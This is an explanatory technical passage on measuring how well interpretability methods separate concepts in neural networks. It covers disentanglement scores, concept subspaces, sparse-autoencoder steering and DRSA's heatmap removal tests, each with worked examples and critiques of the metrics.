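L_CAV measures how badly the directions fit their concepts. CCᵀ is the matrix of cosine similarities between all the directions, and I is what that matrix would be if the directions were all orthogonal. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, and α sets its weight.

On CelebA and a set of artificial bird images, the directions became orthogonal or nearly so within 300 rounds of training. Erogullari and colleagues also measured how well each direction separated images with the concept from images without it. Separation mostly fell slightly, but the change varied by concept, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most. In a test on CelebA, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave high orthogonality and good separation. With much larger values, the directions stayed orthogonal but separated the images far worse.

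Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether the new directions were more useful. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to associate timestamps with blond hair. They also added white boxes, more often to photographs with a timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from the activations helped a little on photographs with timestamps but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. When they subtracted the orthogonal direction instead, the network did well on both. This experiment gives better evidence of separation than the orthogonality score because it measures effects on the network's predictions, including the unwanted side effects of changing one concept, also known as interference.

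The orthogonality score can hide overlap when there are many concepts, because it averages over all of them. If two of 40 directions are identical and all other pairs are orthogonal, the two duplicates still score 0.97 each. Checking each concept's most similar neighbour would reveal the duplicates.

The redundancy score of Dreyer and colleagues measures overlap between neurons. It represents each neuron by the average CLIP embedding of the image patches that activate it most strongly, finds its highest cosine similarity with any other neuron, and averages these maximums over all neurons. Larger image networks tended to be more redundant, though part of the difference could arise because neurons in wider layers have more possible matches. In a VGG-13 network, redundancy rose with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, and fell with a penalty on activations.

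High redundancy is not necessarily a fault, because duplicate neurons can make a network more robust to the loss of any one of them. An accurate explanation of such a network should reveal the duplicates. The score also compares only how the example images look. Dreyer and colleagues point out that neurons for the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish would look similar, although a network that distinguishes these animals would use them differently.

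For explanations made of if-then rules, overlap is measured between the sets of cases that the rules cover. Suppose one rule covers 200 loan applications, another covers 150, and 90 fall under both. The IoU is 90/260, or about 0.35. If both rules predict a refusal, one of them may be partly redundant. If they predict opposite outcomes, the rules conflict on those 90 applications unless the explanation specifies which one takes priority.

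### Overlap expected by chance

Even unrelated explanations overlap to some extent. If two random masks each cover a share p of an image, they share p² of it and together cover 2p − p², so their IoU is about p/(2 − p). With p = 0.2, that is 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11.

| Measure | Random comparison | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Two masks, each covering 5% of the image | 0.03 |
| IoU | Two masks, each covering 20% | 0.11 |
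| IoU | Two masks, each covering 50% | 0.33 |
| Pointing game | One pixel, with a box covering 30% | 0.30 |
| Feature agreement | Top 5 of 20 features | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Two random orders | 0 |
| Orthogonality score | Random directions in a layer of 512 neurons | 0.96 |

Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04 is demanding for small concepts, though it looks low. Suppose a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%. Placing the marks at random would give an IoU of about 0.005, and placing every mark on the concept would give the maximum, 0.1. If the concept covered more than 12.5% of the pixels, the unit could not reach the cut-off even with every mark on the concept.

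Real masks usually overlap with the annotation more than random ones do, because objects and highlighted regions both tend to be near the centre of a photograph. A stricter control is to compare the annotation with the heatmap of a different image.

The last row of the table is the most troubling. Random directions are a control and should score badly, but they score well because they are almost orthogonal in a layer with many neurons, even without training. A high orthogonality score is therefore meaningful only with evidence that the directions represent their concepts, so Erogullari and colleagues tracked how well the directions separated the images.

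No measure of separation between parts shows how those parts affect the class score. In an explanation of the "basketball" score, one part could mark an exit sign and another an empty seat. The two parts share no pixels, and their directions could be orthogonal, but if the network ignores both objects, neither part explains anything about the score. Parts can also be separate in the image but interchangeable for the model, like patches A and B of the four-patch model. Detecting either problem requires changing the parts and measuring the effect on the class score, for example with a removal test for several components.

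## Measuring disentanglement against known concepts

To tell whether a feature represents only one concept, researchers need to know which other concepts are present in each example. If sentences are labelled only as positive or negative, researchers can test whether a feature tracks sentiment, but not whether it also tracks tense. Tests of disentanglement therefore use data in which every example is labelled for several concepts.

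Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated such data from a grammar. Each sentence has a label for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is labeled active, past, negative and fantasy. Generated data also lets researchers control which concepts occur together. If the positive sentences were exactly the ones about science, researchers could not distinguish a latent for positive sentiment from a latent for science.

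### Scores from representation learning

Several common scores come from disentangled representation learning, a field that trains networks so that each number in a layer captures one property of the data. The best known group is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, calculate disentanglement as follows:

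1. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, to predict each concept from all the features together.
2. Record how much feature i contributed to predicting concept j. This is the importance Rᵢⱼ.
3. Divide each feature's importances by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the results Pᵢⱼ.
4. With k concepts, the feature's score is Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log_k(Pᵢⱼ).

Suppose there are two concepts, so the logarithm has base 2. A feature with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53. If the importances are 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A feature that matters for only one concept scores 1.

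Without the division in step 3, a feature with importances of 0.02 and 0.02 would score 0.77, although it favours neither concept. The base of the logarithm must equal the number of concepts for an even split to score 0. With natural logarithms, the feature with importances of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.31. If the dataset had four concepts and the feature were irrelevant to the other two, the correct base would be 4 and the same feature would score 0.5. Scores from datasets with different numbers of concepts are therefore not comparable.

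Completeness applies the same formula to each concept across the features, with the number of features as the base of the logarithm. It is high when only one feature contributes to predicting the concept. Here is an example with three latents.

| | Importance for sentiment | Importance for tense | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Latent 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
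| Completeness | 0.37 | 0.82 | |

Average disentanglement, weighted by each latent's total importance, is 0.88. Sentiment still has low completeness because latents 1 and 2 share it. Completeness also depends on dictionary size. A concept that ten latents share equally has a completeness of 0.5 in a dictionary of 100 latents and 0.75 in one of 10,000.

Informativeness is how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features. An extended version, DCI-ES, adds explicitness, which is high if a very simple classifier is enough to predict them well.

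The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two features that share the most information with a concept:

gap = [I(best feature; concept) − I(second-best feature; concept)] / H(concept)

H is the concept's entropy, the total uncertainty about it, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no concept that is present half the time. If the best feature shares 0.8 bits with such a concept and the second-best shares 0.3, the gap is 0.5. MIG is the average gap over all concepts. It is used as a disentanglement score, but it is closer to a measure of completeness. For example, one feature might have four possible values, one for each combination of two independent yes-or-no concepts. If no other feature carries information about either concept, both gaps are 1, even though the feature mixes the two concepts.

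To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a simpler metric, researchers find the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept and average these correlations. Mueller and colleagues choose the features on training data and calculate the correlations on separate test data. They split concepts with more than two values, such as domain, into a yes-or-no concept for each value. An intermediate MCC is ambiguous because a feature that adds two independent, equally variable concepts has a correlation of 0.71 with each, and a feature that tracks one concept with some noise can have the same correlation with that concept.

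### What a subspace contains and what it leaves behind

Scores for single features don't suit a concept that occupies several directions. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) divides a layer's activations into a concept subspace and the remainder, and trains probes on both. The table shows the paper's four scores for a subspace meant to represent gender, with profession as the other concept.

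| Score | What the probe predicts | From | Measured as | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Gender | The subspace | Accuracy | High |
| Leakage | Gender | The remainder | Accuracy | Low |
| Purity | Profession | The subspace | Error rate | High |
| Interference | Profession | The remainder | Error rate | Low |

Whether a score is high or low depends on how it compares with a probe's performance on the full activations and with the result of always guessing the most common class. If the most common gender makes up 53.5% of the people in the data, the ideal leakage is 53.5%.

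Naowarat and colleagues used BERT's activations for short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. They compared two ways of finding the subspace. The first is multinomial logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier whose weights define the subspace. The second is LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept from activations. These are the results for gender, in per cent.

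| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Reference for a perfect result | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |

Logistic regression and LEACE each found a subspace that retains gender fully. A probe could still predict gender almost perfectly after the logistic regression subspace was removed, but it did only slightly better than guessing after the LEACE subspace was removed. BERT evidently represents gender redundantly, so a subspace with high retention may not be the only one. Conclusions about how BERT arranges a concept may therefore apply to just one of several such subspaces.

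The random subspace is a useful control. It scores perfectly on purity and interference because it is too small to contain much information about profession, and removing it does no damage. Good scores on these two metrics are therefore evidence of disentanglement only if retention is also high.

Disentanglement can also depend on which concept is erased. Erasing gender with LEACE hardly affected profession, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Logistic regression caused no such damage, but it removed much less information about profession, with a leakage of 63.8% compared with 30.0% for LEACE. Some interference may be unavoidable if the concepts are related, as when some professions employ mostly women.

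LEACE guarantees zero leakage to a linear probe, but only on the data used to calculate the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues therefore used separate data to find the subspace, train the probes and test them. In HuBERT, a speech model, they calculated a speaker subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. Leakage fell to 2.7% when they calculated the subspace from the recordings used to train the probes, so they would not have detected it without separate data.

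With larger subspaces based on 1,172 speakers, leakage fell from 39.7% at 40 dimensions to 6.9% at 500, but purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2% because the larger subspace also contained information about speech sounds. Comparing methods by leakage alone would favor methods that simply remove more of the activations.

### Impurity when concepts are correlated

Concept bottleneck models are built to first predict named concepts from the input and then use only those predictions to reach an answer. If a doctor sees that such a model has predicted the wrong grade for a tumour, she can correct the grade and have the model recalculate its answer.

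This works only if the number for tumour grade contains nothing else. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. Whether the cancer has spread matters for treatment but is not one of the model's concepts, so during training the model may learn to encode it in the concepts it does have. Correcting the grade would then also change hidden information about the spread of the cancer.

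Natural correlations make such impurity hard to measure. If bald people in a dataset often have beards, even a perfect "bald" concept helps to predict "beard". A score that counted this as impurity would penalise an accurate concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, address this with the oracle impurity score (OIS), which uses the true labels for comparison:

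OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(learned) − π(true)‖

Here k is the number of concepts. π(learned) is a table of how well a small neural network can predict each concept's label from each learned concept. π(true) is the same table with true labels in place of the learned concepts. The entries in both tables are AUC scores, which are 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences between the tables' entries.

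Suppose the labels "bald" and "beard" predict each other with an AUC of 0.6, and a model's learned concepts predict their own labels perfectly and each other's with an AUC of 0.8. Both of the model's cross-prediction AUCs are 0.2 higher than those of the true labels, so the OIS is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28. If the model's AUCs were compared with 0.5 instead, its score would be 0.42, and even a model whose concepts matched the labels perfectly would score 0.14 instead of 0.

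Impurity can also be spread in small amounts across many learned concepts. The niche impurity score (NIS) tests for this by removing the learned concepts that correlate with a given label above some threshold and predicting the label from the rest. The score is the average AUC of these predictions over all concepts and thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means the remaining concepts predict the label no better than chance. However, NIS does not correct for how well the true labels of other concepts predict the label, so correlated concepts can raise the score even for a model without impurities.

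Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on artificial representations of five correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept's number was between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 bands and used the choice of band to encode the other four concepts, so all five could be read from each number.

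| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 0.047 | 0.226 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| MIG (higher is better) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.995 |

DCI barely changed, probably because its classifier receives all the features at once. Each concept's own number already predicts the concept perfectly, so the classifier gains nothing from the hidden copies. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that MIG's result comes from its estimate of mutual information, which depends on settings such as how finely it divides the values. OIS clearly registered the difference but understated it, since it would have been about 0.75 if its small networks had recovered everything hidden in the numbers.

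An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gives some evidence that the impurity scores matter in practice. They trained two bottleneck models with similar accuracy and corrected randomly chosen concepts. The corrections improved the answers of the model with low OIS and NIS but made the other model's answers worse.

Later work found weaknesses in OIS and NIS. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examined whether models predict a concept from the correct region of an image. Neither score distinguished models that mostly did from models that did not, because both compare predictions with labels and ignore which pixels the predictions came from. Parisini and colleagues propose scores based on how much more information the learned concepts carry about the answer, or about each other, than the true labels do. They report that these scores predict the effects of corrections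 much better than OIS and NIS. OIS also rises when a concept is merely inaccurate, since it counts every difference between the tables.

Debole and colleagues show why a model's final accuracy cannot replace such scores. On CelebA, a bottleneck model that learned its concepts from CLIP predicted a celebrity's gender with an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a model trained on human labels. But the CLIP model's DCI disentanglement was only 0.29, compared with 0.74 for the model trained on human labels. Their version of OIS uses feature importances instead of AUC and omits the square root, so its values are not comparable with those of the original.

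### Changing one concept and checking the others

Except for those from the experiment with corrections, the scores so far measure what researchers can predict from activations. Other tests change the activations and measure whether the intended concept changes while other concepts stay the same.

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures disentanglement using facts about entities such as cities. Suppose researchers think that part of a language model's activations represents a city's country. While the model processes "Paris", they replace the values in that part with those for "Tokyo". The cause score is the share of questions about the country for which the answer changes as intended, here to "Japan". The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes, such as the continent, for which the answer stays the same, here "Europe".

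RAVEL's overall disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. If the replacement changes 80% of the country answers as intended and leaves 60% of the other answers unchanged, the score is 0.7. Changing nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while replacing all the information about Paris gives a cause score of about 1 and an isolation score of about 0. Both cases average about 0.5 without separating any attributes, so 0.5 is a better reference point than 0. Naowarat and colleagues did not use this approach because it relies on text generation, which their models do not do.

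Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR) are tests for SAEs that use probes instead of generated answers. In TPP, researchers train one probe per concept, find the latents most relevant to each probe, and set one concept's latents to zero at a time:

TPP = average fall in the target probe's accuracy − average fall in the other probes' accuracy

If removing the sentiment latents lowers the sentiment probe's accuracy by 0.35 and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 0.05, the score for sentiment is the difference, 0.30. The final score is the average over all concepts.

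SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, researchers train it to recognise professions on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias − accuracy before)

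If removal raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the SCR is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. A high score requires latents that carry information about gender but little about profession. TPP and SCR scores can both vary with the number of latents removed, which is one reason to check their reliability before using them to rank SAEs.

### When separate features have shared effects

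Mueller and colleagues tested directly whether features with good correlational scores also allow selective control. They trained SAEs on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, using 382,459 of their generated sentences, and used another 1,007 for testing. In some training sets, they made positive sentiment and science occur together more often, up to a correlation of 1.

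Mueller and colleagues compared four types of SAE. The standard ReLU and Top-K types differ in how they keep most latents inactive, and SpADE can capture more irregular arrangements of concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the differences between the activations for two sentences. For comparison, they included the model's original neurons, an SAE with random weights, publicly available SAEs trained on ordinary text, and probes trained on the concept labels.

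Probes clearly had the highest MCC until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were generally the best of the SAEs trained on the generated sentences. The public SAEs did about as well, although they had not been trained on these concepts.

The SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most latents were relevant to only one concept, but each concept involved many latents. When Mueller and colleagues limited how many latents a probe could use, performance usually levelled off at about ten latents, though ReLU SAEs needed more. Based on these scores, they expected that steering a latent would affect its own concept or have too little effect, but would not change unrelated concepts.

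To test this, they picked the latent that correlated most with each concept value, such as "positive" or "past". They set it to five times its highest activation in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept's log-odds, a measure of how likely the probe considers the concept. They calculated two ratios:

selectivity = effect on the target / sum of the latent's effects on values of other concepts

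independence = effect on the target / sum of the effects that other concepts' latents have on it

Both use absolute changes and can exceed 1. The table shows the averages for SAEs trained with a correlation of 0.1 between positive sentiment and science.

| SAE | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
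| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

These ratios look worse than the individual side effects because they divide by a sum. For the sentiment value "positive", the sum in selectivity covers two values of voice, two of tense and four of domain. A selectivity of 0.25 means that these eight values changed half as much as the target on average, and 0.84 means that they changed about 15% as much. Most latents still gave far from selective control, although a few did much better than average. The best SSAE latents in Pythia-70M reached a selectivity of 1.29 when the correlation in the training data was 0.9.

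Mueller and colleagues then checked whether the side effects arose because the latents interfered with each other. They steered two latents separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sums predicted the joint effects with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction, so the latents barely interacted. Mueller and colleagues call such latents disjoint. Disjoint latents can still affect the same concept. For example, if one latent raises a concept's log-odds by 1.0, and another that is not supposed to affect the concept raises them by 0.4, the two are disjoint if steering both raises the log-odds by 1.4.

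Correlational scores could not predict this because a latent's effect on the output depends on later layers and can differ from what activates it. Suppose a latent is active only for positive sentences, equally often in every domain. Its DCI disentanglement score is 1 regardless of how later layers use it, because the calculation does not involve them. If those layers use it to promote both cheerful and scientific words, steering it will change the domain as well as the sentiment.

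Low completeness causes a different problem. If ten latents share the sentiment concept, switching off one may have little effect because the other nine remain, much like removing one of the two redundant patches in the four-patch model. Increasing one latent far beyond its usual range while the other nine stay the same may also create activations that never occur with ordinary text, and these could cause some of the measured side effects.

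Choosing different latents did not solve the problem. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had found earlier in 2025 that latents that detect a concept in the input rarely control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen for their estimated influence on the last layer's probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

The experiment covers four simple concepts in artificial sentences, and it measured most effects with probes rather than in the generated text. It shows that high disentanglement on a labelled dataset is compatible with poor control, but not how often steering fails in practice. To support a claim that a feature controls only one concept, researchers need to steer the feature and report the effects on other concepts as well.

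## Measuring whether the parts of a split heatmap are distinct

The scores in the previous section require concept labels, which DRSA does not use. When Chormai and colleagues split the "basketball" heatmap into four, they had no list of correct parts to compare the result with, so they adapted the removal test to work on several heatmaps at once.

### How DRSA finds its subspaces

At the chosen layer, each location in an image has a vector of activations, a. Chormai and colleagues pair it with a context vector, c, which records how the class score responds to each activation. The relevance of a subspace, meaning its contribution to the class score, combines the two:

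R = (Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)

The columns of U are the subspace's axes, so Uᵀa and Uᵀc are the coordinates of a and c along those axes. A direction has high relevance only if the activations and the response are both strong along it and have the same sign.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with a = (3, 1) and c = (0, 2). The total relevance is 3·0 + 1·2 = 2. The relevance is 4 along the diagonal between the two axes and −2 along the other diagonal. One direction can therefore capture more than the total relevance if it excludes the evidence against the class.

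Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), the simpler of the paper's two methods, finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance. The leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ span this subspace. Replacing c with a turns PRCA into a version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations are largest, regardless of the model's response.

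Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA with an ordinary removal test, using only one direction out of 512 in VGG16. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 5.36 for PRCA, 7.92 for PCA and 9.28 for a random direction. The full heatmap scored 5.97, so one direction ranked the patches better than the whole layer did. They attribute this to evidence against the class in the full heatmap, which hides mildly relevant features. On NFNet-F0, a newer image classifier, PRCA had no such advantage (3.84 versus 3.75 for the full heatmap).

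DRSA divides the whole layer into several subspaces and searches for the division with the highest score. For each subspace, it first takes the root mean square of the positive relevance over many activation vectors, which favours a few high values over many moderate ones. For example, relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2. It then averages the square roots of the subspaces' results and squares the average, which favours balance between subspaces. In this step, results of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2. The best divisions therefore have subspaces that each respond strongly to some inputs, with none taking all the relevance.

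DRSA starts from a random rotation and adjusts the axes step by step to raise this score. The score has no term for pixels or overlap, so testing whether the resulting heatmaps highlight different places measures something DRSA does not directly optimise.

### Removing the union

The extended removal test works as follows:

1. Rank the patches separately for each component.
2. At each step, take the next patches from every component's ranking and remove all of them. The set of missing patches is the union of the components' choices.
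3. Record the class score and calculate the area, as for a single heatmap.

If two components both highlight the ball, their patches are the same and the union stays small. If one highlights the ball and the other the court, deleting their patches removes both kinds of evidence and the class score falls faster. A lower area under the score curve therefore counts as better separation.

The area is

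area = Σ w(τ) · [f(x at step τ−1) + f(x at step τ)] / 2

where f is the class score and w(τ) is the width of step τ. The 2022 preprint has a minus sign where this formula has a plus. That must be a misprint. With equal steps, a minus would make all the intermediate scores cancel and leave only the difference between the first and the last, which is the same for every ranking. Every order in the four-patch model would then score 0.375.

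The width of the steps is a less obvious problem. Chormai and colleagues define w(τ) for a single heatmap, as the share of patches removed at step τ. With four components, one step can remove up to four times as many patches, and they don't state whether the horizontal axis then measures each component's own progress or the patches missing from the image.

The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the four-patch model, whose class score is 2·max(A, B) + C, one component ranks the patches A, B, C, D and the other ranks them C, D, A, B. The first step removes A and C, and the second removes B and D. If both components rank the patches A, B, C, D, each step removes only one patch.

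| Orders of the two components | Scores | Area per step | Area per share of patches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| A, B, C, D twice | 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Two random orders (average) | 3, 2.31, 1.19, 0.31, 0 | 1.33 | 1.87 |

The two different orders do better than the two identical ones when measured per step, but worse when measured by the share of patches removed. They do worse by share because the first two patches they remove (A and C) lower the class score to 2, while the first two that the identical orders remove (A and B) lower it to 1. Measuring per step therefore favours components that choose different patches. Measuring by share favours components that jointly choose the patches that matter most, and it does not penalise duplicates.

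The last row of the table shows the weakness of the per-step axis. Two random orders contain no information about the model, yet their average of 1.33 is slightly better than 1.375, the best possible result for a single order. Because the orders differ, together they empty the image faster. Splitting a heatmap can therefore lower the area even if the split is meaningless, so a split must be compared with a random split into the same number of parts, not just with the unsplit heatmap.

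### The comparison and its results

For each of 50 ImageNet classes (every twentieth class), Chormai and colleagues fitted four subspaces to 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images. They ran the test on separate validation images, removing patches of 16 × 16 pixels and filling the gaps by inpainting from the neighbouring pixels. They repeated the comparison with two attribution methods, two versions of VGG16 and NFNet-F0, and with a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, for which they used seven classes.

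DRSA had three main baselines. The first was a random division of the layer, averaged over three draws. The second used subspaces built from Network Dissection's concept labels. The third, an ablation called DSA, replaces DRSA's context vector with the activations, so it ignores the model's response. Lower scores in the table are better, and the last column gives the largest error bar in each row.

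| Network and attribution method | Unsplit | Random | Network Dissection | DSA | DRSA | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 2.81 | ±0.20 |
| VGG16 (Network Dissection), LRP | 4.98 | 3.47 | 3.03 | 2.80 | 2.53 | ±0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | – | 1.96 | 1.96 | ±0.08 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.54 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 2.76 | 2.52 | ±0.25 |
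| VGG16 (Network Dissection), Shapley | 5.20 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 2.64 | 2.45 | ±0.21 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | – | 2.40 | 2.16 | ±0.40 |

In the first row, DRSA lowers the score by 3.16 compared with the unsplit heatmap, but a random split lowers it by 1.90, or 60% as much. With Shapley values on the same network, a random split achieves 85% of DRSA's reduction and beats the subspaces from Network Dissection. Comparing DRSA only with the unsplit heatmap would therefore make the method look far better than it is.

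These results suggest, but don't prove, that the horizontal axis counted steps rather than patches removed. Splitting at random would otherwise be unlikely to help this much, although heatmaps from random subspaces still contain some information about the model. If the axis did count steps, the random control is also too weak, because its four heatmaps resemble one another more than DRSA's do and so probably remove fewer patches per step. Plotting the class score against the number of patches removed would show how much of DRSA's remaining lead comes from removing better patches rather than more patches.

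The gap between DSA and DRSA shows how much the paper's main idea, taking the model's response into account, contributes. The gap is 0.39 in the first row, about twice the largest error bar, but in both rows with Shapley values and on ResNet18 it is no larger than the error bar. On NFNet-F0 the two methods tie. The error bars may overstate the uncertainty in this gap, since all the methods were tested on the same classes and a hard class raises every score. Calculating the difference class by class would remove that shared variation. The Shapley results are also less certain because they use only ten images per class.

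DRSA scored at least as well as DSA in all six rows. This consistency is better evidence than the gap in any single row, although the rows aren't independent because they share images and networks. Chormai and colleagues ran further tests on VGG16 with different layers and 2, 4, 8 or 16 subspaces, and DRSA beat DSA in most cases.

They had also used a removal test to choose the attribution methods and settings. For NFNet-F0, two LRP settings scored 3.54 and 3.64, and they chose the slightly worse one because its heatmaps looked less noisy, so plausibility influenced which setting entered the comparison.

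### Checking the heatmaps directly

Chormai and colleagues also propose a separability score that needs no removals. For the score R of each pixel p in each component k, it is

separability = Σ over p of (highest R among the components) − (highest total of any component)

Suppose an ordinary heatmap gives each of two patches a score of 2. Splitting it into (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives a separability of 4 − 2 = 2, while splitting it into identical halves, (1, 1) and (1, 1), gives 2 − 2 = 0. On VGG16 with LRP, separability was 7.24 for DRSA, 5.03 for DSA and 2.16 for random subspaces.

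Large scores that cancel out can inflate this measure. The split (6, −4) and (−4, 6) also adds up to (2, 2), but its separability is 12 − 2 = 10. A high value may mean that the components highlight different places, or only that each contains strong evidence that another cancels. On NFNet-F0, DRSA's separability was 1.94 and DSA's was 1.13, but there was no measurable difference between them in how quickly the class score fell in the removal test.

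### Concepts in the same place

Both measures rely on the assumption that different concepts occupy different places. Chormai and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by their focus on convolutional networks, in which they take visual patterns to be spatially separate. But a network can use the colour and the texture of the same patch as separate evidence. Two components that isolated these concepts perfectly would select the same patches, so they would score as duplicates on the removal test.

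In their own example of butterfly species, they interpret one subspace as a texture of white dots and another as an orange and black texture. Both patterns are on the monarch's wings. Separating them is useful because the admiral butterfly also has the white dots, but doing so would not improve the score on either measure.

The removal test also cannot detect a component that mixes concepts. Suppose patches A and B show the wheels of a bicycle, and C and D show its rider. One component ranks the patches A, B, C, D and the other ranks them C, D, A, B, so each covers one object before the next. If their second patches are swapped, the orders begin with A, D and C, B, and each component mixes wheels and rider. The score stays the same because the union of their patches is still A and C after one step and all four patches after two.

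The names people give the components therefore remain untested. DRSA's largest improvement on VGG16 was for the class "zebra". In the main text, Chormai and colleagues describe the components for this class as shape, texture and surroundings, but in the supplement they describe them as the body, the legs, the upper part of the body and other features.

There is evidence of what one component represents. VGG16 partly relies on watermarks of Chinese characters to recognise cartons, because many training photographs of cartons contain them. One DRSA subspace highlighted these watermarks. On 100 hand-labelled photographs, its relevance distinguished images with a watermark from those without, with an AUC of 0.909. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the images of other classes lowered VGG16's accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's relevance above its usual level from the "carton"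 score recovered 3.6 percentage points. The usual level was left in because the subspace also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark.

### What later work changed

*Disentangled Explanations for Neural Network Predictions on Audio Data*, a master's thesis by Harck, applied DRSA to a network that recognises music genres. As a control, it split the heatmaps for each genre using the subspaces of each of the ten genres in turn. According to *Evaluation of Findings*, a summary on the thesis's website, a genre's own subspaces consistently scored best, which is evidence against the suspicion that DRSA merely divides the sound into frequency bands. The result was weak for rock, where rock and blues subspaces scored similarly and splitting the heatmap brought little improvement. In the summary, higher areas are better, which reverses the original convention, so the numbers are not comparable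 with those for images.

Other work omits either the removal test or relevance. Erogullari and colleagues produced heatmaps for pairs of concepts before and after making the concepts' directions orthogonal. The earlier heatmaps often showed the presence of one concept as evidence against the other, and this effect was much weaker in the later ones. The researchers measured only the directions and judged the heatmaps by eye. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) finds subspaces from the distribution of activations alone, which makes it closer to DSA than to DRSA. Its subspaces could therefore capture patterns that the model represents but hardly uses.

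*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) extends the comparison to 500 ImageNet classes and attaches a name to each concept's heatmap. It gives every competing method the same network, data and number of concepts. The number of concepts must match whenever having more parts can improve the score. However, its heatmaps show where a concept helps to reconstruct the activations, not how much the concept contributed to the class score.

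The most direct reconsideration is *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the DRSA study. It argues that removal tests cannot readily compare methods whose parts differ in kind, such as pixels, waves and learned image fragments. Its method, DictXAI, describes an image as a sum of dictionary elements and attributes the prediction to those elements.

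Their replacement test adds a watermark to every training image of the handwritten digit 6. For each explanation method, they find the parts that overlap most with the watermark, remove them from the training images and train a new network. They then test the network on images in which the watermark appears equally often with every digit. Removing too little leaves the network dependent on the watermark, and removing parts that also contain pieces of the digits makes it worse at recognising digits. The test therefore penalises parts that mix the watermark with the digit, which the union test cannot do.

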